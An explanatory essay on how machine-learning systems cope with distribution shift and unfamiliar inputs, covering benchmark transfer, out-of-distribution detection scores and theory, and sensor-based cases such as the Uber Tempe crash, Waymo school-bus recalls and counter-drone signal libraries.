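These figures don't show how large the loss usually is, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out real changes of setting that they found caused no appreciable drop. These included recognizing objects for self-driving cars in different places and predicting where certain proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell.

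The specialised training methods of the time didn't recover much of the lost accuracy. On new cameras, CORAL scored 32.8 and IRM 15.1, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training. On the new hospital, CORAL's accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training.

Newer methods look somewhat better on at least one standard test. In *PACS*, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, researchers leave one style out of the training data and test on it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training and 87.3% for GMoE, the best newer method. But accuracy varies widely between styles. Ordinary training gets 95.9% on photographs and 76.0% on cartoons, and GMoE does no better than ordinary training on sketches. The loss of accuracy depends at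 least as much on the new setting as on the training method.

### Whether benchmark scores carry over

A ranger choosing among several classifiers will probably pick the one with the best published score. That is sensible only if the best classifier in familiar settings is also the best in new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this holds in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data.

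For many changes of setting, the points fell almost exactly on a line once the researchers had rescaled the axes. $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, is 1 for a perfect line. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a re-creation of a small image dataset, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line. The fit was weaker for the camera traps, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 for networks that were first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for networks that weren't.

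In most cases the line lies below the diagonal, so the models do worse on the new data, but in a predictable order. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Inputs with the label $+1$ scatter around a point $\mu$ and those with the label $-1$ around $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. A linear classifier weights the coordinates of the input by $\theta$, adds them up and reports the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

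$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. In the new setting, the distance between the two groups changes by a factor $\alpha$ and the spread by a factor $\gamma$, and the centres also move in some random direction. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given $\theta$, so this last change hardly matters, and

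$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$$

The factor $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every classifier, so they all lie on one line.

Suppose three classifiers score 90%, 95% and 99% at the old cameras. If the factor for the new forest is 0.7, they will score 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% there. If it is 0.3, they will score 65%, 69% and 76%. The classifiers rank the same in both cases, but the middle one loses 7.5 points in the first and 26 in the second. The ranger can't tell from the old scores which factor applies, because the factor describes the change between the two places.

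The linear trend can therefore coexist with a much more pessimistic view. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O’Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that a benchmark score is evidence of performance elsewhere only if the test images vary in the same way as the images the system will be used on. No test set can cover all the ways that distance, angle, background and the other species present can combine in a task as open as spotting an animal in the wild. They conclude that most, and perhaps all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks.

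Their perspective article reports no new experiments and relies on published examples. They cite the fall to 36% for the classifier MLWIC2, but not its 91% in Saskatchewan. The omitted figure supports their argument, because MLWIC2 scored 96.8% on its benchmark and then anywhere from 36% to 91% in new settings, and the benchmark score could not be used to predict where in that range it would fall.

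I think it goes beyond the evidence to add that benchmark scores may be unrelated, or even inversely related, to true error rates.

Miller and colleagues found the opposite for thousands of models, and the article's examples concern other questions. In one, the models with the best computer-vision scores for tracking the posture of birds in flocks weren't the most accurate when people checked the results by hand. Two measures of success can rank models differently even in the same place. Another example uses images deliberately altered to fool the classifier, and Miller and colleagues' own model predicts that the line can break down in that case.

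### Exceptions to the line

Sometimes even the ranking of models changes in a new setting. On the WILDS tumour slides, Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. The spread remained large after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Since some networks reached 95%, the new hospital's slides can't be much harder to classify. A hospital choosing a network by its accuracy at the familiar hospitals would have had little idea how well it would work on new slides.

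Two papers from 2025 argue that such exceptions matter more than the neat plots suggest. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the line to the choice of test data. It argues that popular benchmarks lack the kind of change that makes shortcuts fail, so relying on them doesn't lower a model's score.

A variant of the fox and badger example shows the effect of such a change. Suppose the animal's outline indicates the right species 90% of the time in both forests, while its position in the frame does so 95% of the time in the old forest and 50% in the new one. A classifier that relies on position is then more accurate than one that relies on outline in the old forest (95% to 90%), but less accurate in the new one (50% to 90%). If the available classifiers differ mainly in how much they rely on position,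 the line slopes downwards, and the classifier with the highest benchmark score will be the least accurate in the new forest.

In the other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for such reversals inside existing benchmarks. They argue that pooling different kinds of test example can produce an upward line. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to a second. He then searched for groups of examples in the second setting that the best models from the first tended to get wrong. The team separated out examples that are hard to classify, to avoid mistaking difficulty for the effect of a shortcut.

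A search of this kind will always find some examples on which good models happen to do badly, so it matters whether the examples in each group have anything in common. The researchers report that they do, and that such groups appear in widely used benchmarks. If so, a classifier could improve on average in a new forest but get worse on, say, animals photographed at night, and the overall accuracy would not show the decline.

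### Testing on local data

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray propose that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a score to hold. They also want papers to link to tools that let readers run a model on their own labelled images, as some model-hosting websites already do. Until better benchmarks exist, they consider the only true evaluation of a model to be a test on data from the place where it is meant to be used.

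Such a test can be small. By Hoeffding's inequality, 200 labelled photographs drawn at random from the new forest give an estimate within about 10 percentage points of the true accuracy there, with 95% probability, and 500 give one within about 6. Either sample size would easily have distinguished the Saskatchewan result from the Missouri one. The ranger can also run several classifiers on the same photographs, in case their benchmark rankings don't hold in the new forest.

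The formula assumes independent photographs, so 200 photographs from 50 bursts provide less information than 200 from separate visits. A small sample also provides very little information about accuracy on rare species. A species that appears in one photograph out of 200 will turn up about once in a 200-photograph test, and it may be the one the ranger most wants to find. Photographs from June only measure accuracy in June, so the ranger would have to repeat the test when the leaves fall.

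## Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

By testing the software on 500 local photographs, the ranger can learn how often it is wrong in the new forest, but not which of next week's photographs it will get wrong. The software would be more useful if it could flag a photograph of an animal missing from its training data and let a person name the animal. Most methods for this task, OOD detection, don't change the classifier. They score how unfamiliar each photograph is and flag those with high enough scores.

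### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score uses the confidence that the classifier already reports. With $p_k(x)$ as the softmax confidence in label $k$, the maximum softmax probability gives the unfamiliarity score

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

The score is 1 minus the probability given to the top label, so a photograph whose top label gets 95% scores 0.05, and one whose top label gets 30% scores 0.70. This measures doubt between the known labels rather than unfamiliarity. A blurred picture that could be a roe deer or a muntjac scores high even if the training data contain thousands of both, while an unknown animal that looks much like a fox scores low.

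The softmax gives the same confidences for scores of 2 and 0 as for −8 and −10. The energy score also depends on their overall level:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

The energy is −2.1 for the first pair and 7.9 for the second, so a program can flag the second photograph and not the first. However, the training error depends only on the confidences, so training doesn't necessarily give familiar photographs higher scores than unfamiliar ones. An unknown animal with strongly fox-like features will still get a high fox score and so a low energy. Far from the training data, where confidence climbs towards 100%, the top score often rises too, which lowers the energy.

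### Scores from distances between features

Just before a network computes its scores, it reduces the photograph to a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in ResNet-50). Photographs of the same species tend to have similar features, so a photograph whose features are far from those of every species in the training data may show something new.

Write $z(x)$ for the features of a photograph, $\mu_k$ for the average features of the training photographs with label $k$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the features around these averages. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest average, measured in units of normal variation:

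$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k\,(z(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z(x)-\mu_k)$$

Suppose two features are uncorrelated among foxes and have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A photograph that differs from the fox average by 3 in the first feature scores 9, but one that differs by 10 in the second scores only 1.

This score treats every species as a single cloud of the same shape, and it adds up differences across all features, including irrelevant ones. If 2,048 features vary normally and independently, familiar photographs have a squared distance of about 2,048 from their own species' average, with a standard deviation of 64. If an unknown animal resembles a fox except in one feature, where it is five standard deviations from the fox average, that difference adds only 25. If the program used just 32 features, including the one that matters, the average would be 32 and the standard deviation 8,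 so an extra 25 would stand out.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in four networks trained on ImageNet. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and the 32 combinations that worked best for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

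The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It rescales every list of features to length 1, written $\hat z$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training photograph, $\hat z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat z(x) - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The result depends on $k$. If $k$ is 50 and a rare species has only 20 training photographs, the 50th closest photograph always shows another species, so the rare one may look unfamiliar. If $k$ is 1, a single odd training photograph can make everything near it look familiar. The program also has to store features from the training photographs and search through them. Neither distance score can detect an unknown animal if the network gives it the same features as a known one.

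### Thresholds, abstention and conformal prediction

To turn a score into a decision, developers pick a threshold $\lambda$ and flag every photograph with $S(x) \ge \lambda$. With abstention, the software withholds its label for a flagged photograph and passes it to a person. Nobody has examples of every unknown animal, so developers often choose $\lambda$ using only familiar photographs, for instance so that 5% of them are flagged. This limits unnecessary checks but does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unknown animals.

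Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives such thresholds a guarantee. In its basic form it produces a list of possible labels instead of one. The developers take $m$ labelled photographs that played no part in training and compute, for each, 1 minus the confidence in the correct label. They sort these values and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$, rounded up, as the cut-off $q$. For a new photograph, the list $C(x)$ contains every label with a confidence of at least $1-q$. Then

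$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 999 photographs and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 900th value. If $q$ is 0.7, the list contains every species with at least 30% confidence. A clear picture might give "fox" and a blurred one "roe deer or muntjac". The ranger could accept the lists with one label and check the others by eye.

The proof relies only on ranking. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, its value is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This works for any classifier, although a poor one produces long lists. The 90% is an average over all photographs, so the figure for a rare species can be much lower. It also doesn't mean that 90% of the one-label lists are correct.

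The ranking argument fails in the new forest because the new photograph no longer comes from the same source. The classifier that identifies foxes and badgers, for example, uses outline and position, but position stops being informative after the move. If the developers aim for lists that contain the right species 98% of the time at the old cameras, the lists contain it 99% of the time there but 95% of the time in the new forest, so they omit it five times as often after the move. Other changes can lower that rate much further. The guarantee is worthless for a novel class, because the correct label can't be on any list.

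The ranger can restore the guarantee by taking the $m$ photographs from the new forest, for as long as conditions there stay the same. Under pure covariate shift, the ranger could instead give more weight to old photographs of the kinds that are more common in the new forest, but this requires knowing how much more common they are, and the old photographs may not include some kinds.

The same ranking argument applies to an unfamiliarity score. It can guarantee that the detector flags at most about 5% of familiar photographs, but it doesn't limit how many unknown animals the detector misses.

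### Near and far classes

How many unfamiliar inputs go undetected depends on how closely they resemble the known classes. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) separates near-OOD images, which differ from the training data only in class, from far-OOD images, which also differ in visual style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to about 40 methods and to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives its AUROC figures for the four scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

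| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 93.0% |

No score is best in every case, and the Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance on the near ImageNet classes. The best result for those classes, 82.2%, came from combining a different score with more varied changes to the training images.

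Part of the gap between near and far on ImageNet comes from how the collections were grouped. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to judge nearness by meaning across ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the collections by how difficult they were for detectors. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) puts two of their far collections in the near group. The gap is also sometimes reversed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the maximum softmax score does slightly better on near images (80.3%) than on far ones (77.8%), and in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) most methods did better on the near set.

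Still, much of the later progress has been on far images. *OODD* (2025), a method that adapts during use, reached an AUROC of 93.6% for far images on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.4% for nearest neighbours, but it detected near images only about as well as earlier methods. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on images and text together, reports 96.7% on a far collection of textures and 84.2% on NINCO, a hand-checked near collection.

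The hardest current test comes from errors in ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 ImageNet test images that show something outside the dataset's 1,000 classes, such as a freshwater fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepted. Papers call this share FPR@95, but some, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, use that name for the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With their most accurate classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each collection, the share of unfamiliar images accepted was 1.2% for a collection of plants, 16.9% for NINCO and 65.0% for the 655 ImageNet images.

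These images are harder than typical unknown objects because people had already mistaken them for known classes. But the researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing how the detectors performed, which inflates the results.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written names. When they added about 19,600 language-model-generated names of things similar to the known classes, the best model still accepted 51.3% of the unfamiliar images. When they added the correct names of the objects in the 655 images, it accepted 6.0%. The model therefore largely had the features needed for detection, but using them required knowing in advance what the unknown objects would be.

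The familiar images in all these tests come from the old setting, but the ranger's foxes and badgers now appear in a darker forest. Zhang and colleagues imitated this change by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes and counting them as familiar. When the new classes resembled ImageNet's, the AUROC of the maximum softmax score fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than 10 points. Detectors tend to mistake a known class in new conditions for a new class.

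Newer benchmarks go beyond everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also covers OpenMIBOOD, a medical benchmark, and re-tunes methods for each benchmark because most methods were developed on natural images. Where a benchmark provides sample OOD images, the tuning uses those too, which a ranger couldn't do without knowing which unlisted animals live in the forest.

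### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method can be reliable across all kinds of unknown input. In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled familiar examples and returns a function that either names an input or flags it. The test inputs come from a mixture $D$ of familiar and novel ones, in unknown proportions. If $R_D$ is the average error on this mixture and $H$ the set of available functions, detection is learnable when some algorithm satisfies

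$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \min_{h \in H} R_D(h) \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every mixture under consideration. In other words, with enough familiar examples, it must come close to the best available function whatever the novel inputs turn out to be.

If familiar and novel inputs can be mixed in any way, no algorithm can tell which inputs are unfamiliar, except in trivial cases. The obstacle is overlap between the two kinds of input. Suppose a system trained on photographs of badgers and foxes is given a photograph of a dark, blurred shape from a new forest. The shape could be a badger or an animal the system wasn't trained on. Whether to flag it depends on how common that other animal is in the new forest, and no number of badger and fox photographs can show that.

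The extended version by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also treats the case where familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, so a perfect detector could exist. Detection is still not learnable if $H$ has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, can flag any given input and contains functions that accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. The training examples will leave gaps that either familiar or novel inputs may occupy. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but there are so many possible ones that meeting it helps little with a real training set.

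Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere, but they show that detection is learnable in some cases. If only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when one function in $H$ can be nearly optimal both for the familiar inputs and for every kind of novel input that might accompany them. They say that images with clearly different content and style are a learnable case, which fits the better benchmark results for far classes.

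These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't imply that a particular detector will fail in a particular forest. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic. They use a weaker standard, in which the number of examples needed may differ from case to case, and show that detection can then be learned in several settings where the earlier standard made it impossible. This is of limited help to the ranger, who can't work out the number of examples beforehand because it depends on the unknown situation.

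### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that feature distances and confidence don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature distances measure whether a network's features are unusual, and confidence measures whether the choice between known labels is difficult.

In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was tested on pictures of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

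A system can have low confidence on familiar images and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, which lowers confidence even though the photographs are familiar. Scores based on confidence separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures got confidences as high as familiar images did, so the scores did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

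Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies:

- An ensemble trains several networks and treats their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. But disagreement shrinks as the familiar data grow, and with unlimited data it would vanish, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.
- Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about a sample of outside images. This improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed.
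- An extra "other" class works for things that resemble its examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", put bottles and cans in that class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice.

Another remedy is to estimate how common each input is among familiar inputs and flag the rare ones. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel inputs follow one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, but 2 is about 7 times as likely under the novel distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar one. A system can't tell the two values apart in this way without knowing something about the novel inputs.

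Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, to estimate the best any score could do. Even with features from the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult collection was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong. Their classifier was linear and used only the last layer's features, so a more flexible one, or one that used several layers, might do better.

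### A flag can still predict errors

The ranger may care only whether a photograph's label is wrong, not whether the photograph is strictly out of distribution. In that case, a score that measures doubt between labels can be useful even if it measures novelty poorly.

The fox and badger classifier is right 70% of the time in the new forest. Its two cues disagree on half of the photographs there, and on these it has 50% confidence and is right half the time. If it abstains on them, 90% of the labels it gives are correct. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, even though the photographs show no new species and the confidence scores are badly calibrated. But the classifier gives the remaining labels with about 99% confidence, and one in ten is wrong, compared with about one in eighty at the old cameras.

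This reply changes how one should judge a detector, although the scores for the unknown animal that looks like a fox are still poor. If the classifier mislabeled most of the familiar photographs that a detector flags, the detector's false alarms are less wasteful than its AUROC suggests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a comparison of 56 versions of ResNet-50, helps here by measuring detection separately against correctly and incorrectly classified familiar images.

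A score's ability to predict errors should be tested in each new setting. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten algorithms on the related task of estimating a model's overall accuracy on unlabeled new data. Across 1,444 models and 29 datasets, the algorithms were effective for some changes in the data, such as artificial image corruptions, but not for all the complex changes that occur in practice.

### Most alarms are false when novelty is rare

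Suppose 10 of the next 10,000 photographs show an animal that isn't on the list. A detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, which is about 500. Of roughly 509 alarms, about 500 are false, so an alarm has a 1.8% chance of being real:

$$\frac{9}{9 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990} \approx 0.018$$

If this detector's scores follow normal curves of equal width for familiar and novel photographs, its AUROC is about 98%, well above the near-class results on ImageNet. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector for NINCO would catch about 8 of the 10 animals, and the best one for the Fi-ImageNet-1k images would catch 3 or 4. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 9 of the animals could flag no more than about 0.09% of familiar photographs. A move to a darker forest is likely to raise the false-alarm rate, and at 20% there would be about 2,000 false alarms.

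Whether this is acceptable depends on how much work each alarm creates. If the ranger only has to glance at each photograph, checking 509 instead of 10,000 to find nine of the ten animals saves a lot of work. If each alarm means a drive into the forest, the detector is useless. And if 200 of the 500 familiar photographs it flags have the wrong species label, the ranger who checks them corrects those labels too.

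## How do sensor-fed systems handle something missing from their library?

The ranger's camera trap supplies new photographs every night, but the classifier that labels them stays the same. Other systems take in readings many times a second from radar, lasers, radio receivers or gas sensors. They usually don't learn about a new object when they encounter it either, because new readings don't change the function that interprets them.

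### Live readings don't retrain the model

Write $x_t$ for the readings at time $t$ and $\theta$ for the parameters. Many sensor-fed systems also keep a state $s_t$, a short-term record of recent measurements, such as where each nearby object has been. Then

$$s_t = g_\theta(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \hat y_t = f_\theta(s_t)$$

Each sensor reading changes the state and so may change the output $\hat y_t$. The parameters $\theta$ have no time index because they keep their values until the developers install a new version. After five seconds of measurements, a car's computer may have a good record of where a strange object has been, but if its list of labels had no name for the object at the start, it still won't have one.

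Updating these systems takes human work. *DroneShield Advances Decision Advantage with Q2 2026 Software Release* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that the counter-drone company DroneShield added new drone and controller profiles to its library through a quarterly software release. Acubed's *Beyond the Image* describes a similar cycle at an Airbus company that works on camera-guided landing. Staff record the season, time of day and other conditions for each image, use these records to find conditions missing from their data, and collect more images before training new models.

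Some methods adjust a system's parameters during use. Live readings come without correct labels, so these methods must rely on the system's own predictions or on general statistics of the readings. A method that treats the system's predictions as correct can reinforce its mistakes.

### A system can track an object it can't name

Sensor-fed systems usually work in stages. They first detect that something is there, for example because laser light bounces back from a stretch of road that should be empty. They then track it by linking successive detections into one moving object, classify it by giving it a label, predict where it will go, and choose an action.

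Only classification needs a list of labels. Suppose a car's sensors detect something 5.0 metres to the left of the car's path and, half a second later, 4.3 metres to the left. The object is approaching the path at 1.4 metres per second. If $d$ is its distance from the path and $v$ the rate at which that distance changes, here −1.4, the simplest forecast for $\tau$ seconds ahead is

$$\hat d(t+\tau) = d(t) + v\tau$$

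This reaches zero after about 3.1 seconds, so the car can brake whether the object is a person, a deer or a shopping trolley. A label can improve the forecast, since a deer may bolt, but a wrong label can make it worse.

Wrong and changing labels from driving software contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software computed. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

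According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and, for most labelled objects, a likely goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. If an object's label changed, the software ignored all its earlier positions. An object labelled "other" got no goal and was treated as stationary, so the software considered it a possible obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path.

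| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
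| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The system tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before the crash until the impact and reported no sensor faults. The radar estimated her speed, but the software treated the first lidar detection as a new object with no history. Even when a label lasted long enough for history to build up, the software predicted movement along the left lane, because that was the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles.

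A correct forecast of the woman's path 2.5 seconds before the crash could have given the car enough room to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, not counting any delay in the brakes. A second later, only 28 metres remained, and the software planned to steer to the right of what it treated as a stationary object, although the woman was walking from left to right.

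The software also delayed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software began slowing the car only gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its safety culture.

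The Tempe crash is an imperfect example of a novel class, because the software had labels for pedestrians and bicyclists, although none of the recorded labels was "pedestrian". The crash is better evidence that the stages after detection should not depend too heavily on the label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, which would help with any object, including one the classifier had never learned.

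### School buses, floods and closed roads

Recent records of driverless cars also show failures at different stages. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A car operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus and past its left side while students were getting off.

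A shortage of school buses in the training data does not seem to explain why Waymo's cars improperly passed them. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week. Waymo gave a different cause when it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were already programmed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

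Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Its fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, and a test drive can easily miss a fault this rare.

Waymo had installed a correction by 17 November, but the violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a human assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car had abstained as designed, but the person gave the wrong answer. A system that refers difficult cases to people can only be as reliable on those cases as the people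 who answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. The rate of incidents may not have risen, since the faulty update was in wide use for about two months and the later incidents could come from a much longer period. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

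Gaps in the data may still have contributed to the violations. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a critical commentary by Koopman, quotes a Waymo statement that the company had worked with Austin's school district to collect data on various light patterns and conditions. Waymo would have little need for such data if a single prediction rule explained every violation.

A Waymo car's sensors detected floodwater, but its software chose the wrong action. On 20 April 2026, the empty car approached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather information and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive. This uses context, but it works by keeping the cars away from a situation that the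 software handles badly.

Failures in freeway construction zones are closer to a true gap in recognition. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs six times in April 2026 and drove into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the cars in the May incidents failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

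Its new software is meant to recognise construction zones better, and it also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. The software can do this without identifying the zone with certainty, but it still needs some sign that something is wrong, which a car that misses the closure entirely would not have.

### Radio signals that match no known drone

Makers of counter-drone equipment face a harder problem, because people keep building new drones, some designed to avoid detection. Many drones exchange radio signals with a controller, and a radio-frequency (RF) sensor can compare those signals with a library of signatures. One entry might describe bursts of 2 milliseconds every 10 milliseconds, with a tolerance of 10%. If somebody modifies the drone to send 3-millisecond bursts every 14 milliseconds, it no longer matches the entry, and a sensor that only searches for matches shows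 the operator nothing.

Wideband sensing reverses the order. The receiver covers a broad range of frequencies, and the software picks out any transmission stronger than the background noise before comparing it with the library. The modified drone therefore appears on the operator's screen, but without a name.

Many things besides new drones produce unfamiliar signals. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* points out that such a signal may come from equipment unrelated to drones. Even when it comes from a drone, the signal doesn't show why the drone is there or whether it is a threat. The drone could, for example, be a farmer's new crop sprayer that isn't in the library yet. When novel drones are rare, most alarms about unfamiliar signals will be false, for the same reason as with the camera trap.

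DroneShield's latest detection software, RfAI-3, combines wideband sensing with a library. The company released it on 28 July 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Droneshield releases third generation RfAI focusing on wideband detection*. If a transmission matches a known drone, the software names the drone. If it doesn't, DroneShield says, the software creates a signature for the transmission, ranks it against the other signals and shows it to the operator with a confidence assessment.

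The system can use the new signature as a reference later, so it could recognise on Thursday that Tuesday's unknown transmitter had come back, though it still couldn't identify it. A system can add such entries without retraining the model that reads the signals, but a person has to find out what each one represents. For example, Hannam (2025), in *Custom Drone Library Enhances Drone Detection with Operator-Owned Intelligence*, describes the company MyDefence's product as a preloaded library to which armed forces add their own signatures.

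DroneShield's *RfAI-3* product page goes further, claiming that the software classifies drone signals nobody has encountered before, as well as detecting them. For a drone missing from its records, the software can at most give a broad label such as "probably a drone". DroneShield's *RfAI-3* launch article describes a model that looks for anomalies characteristic of drones. The model must have learned those characteristics from earlier drones, so it could still give a low rank to a new drone whose signal looks more like Wi-Fi.

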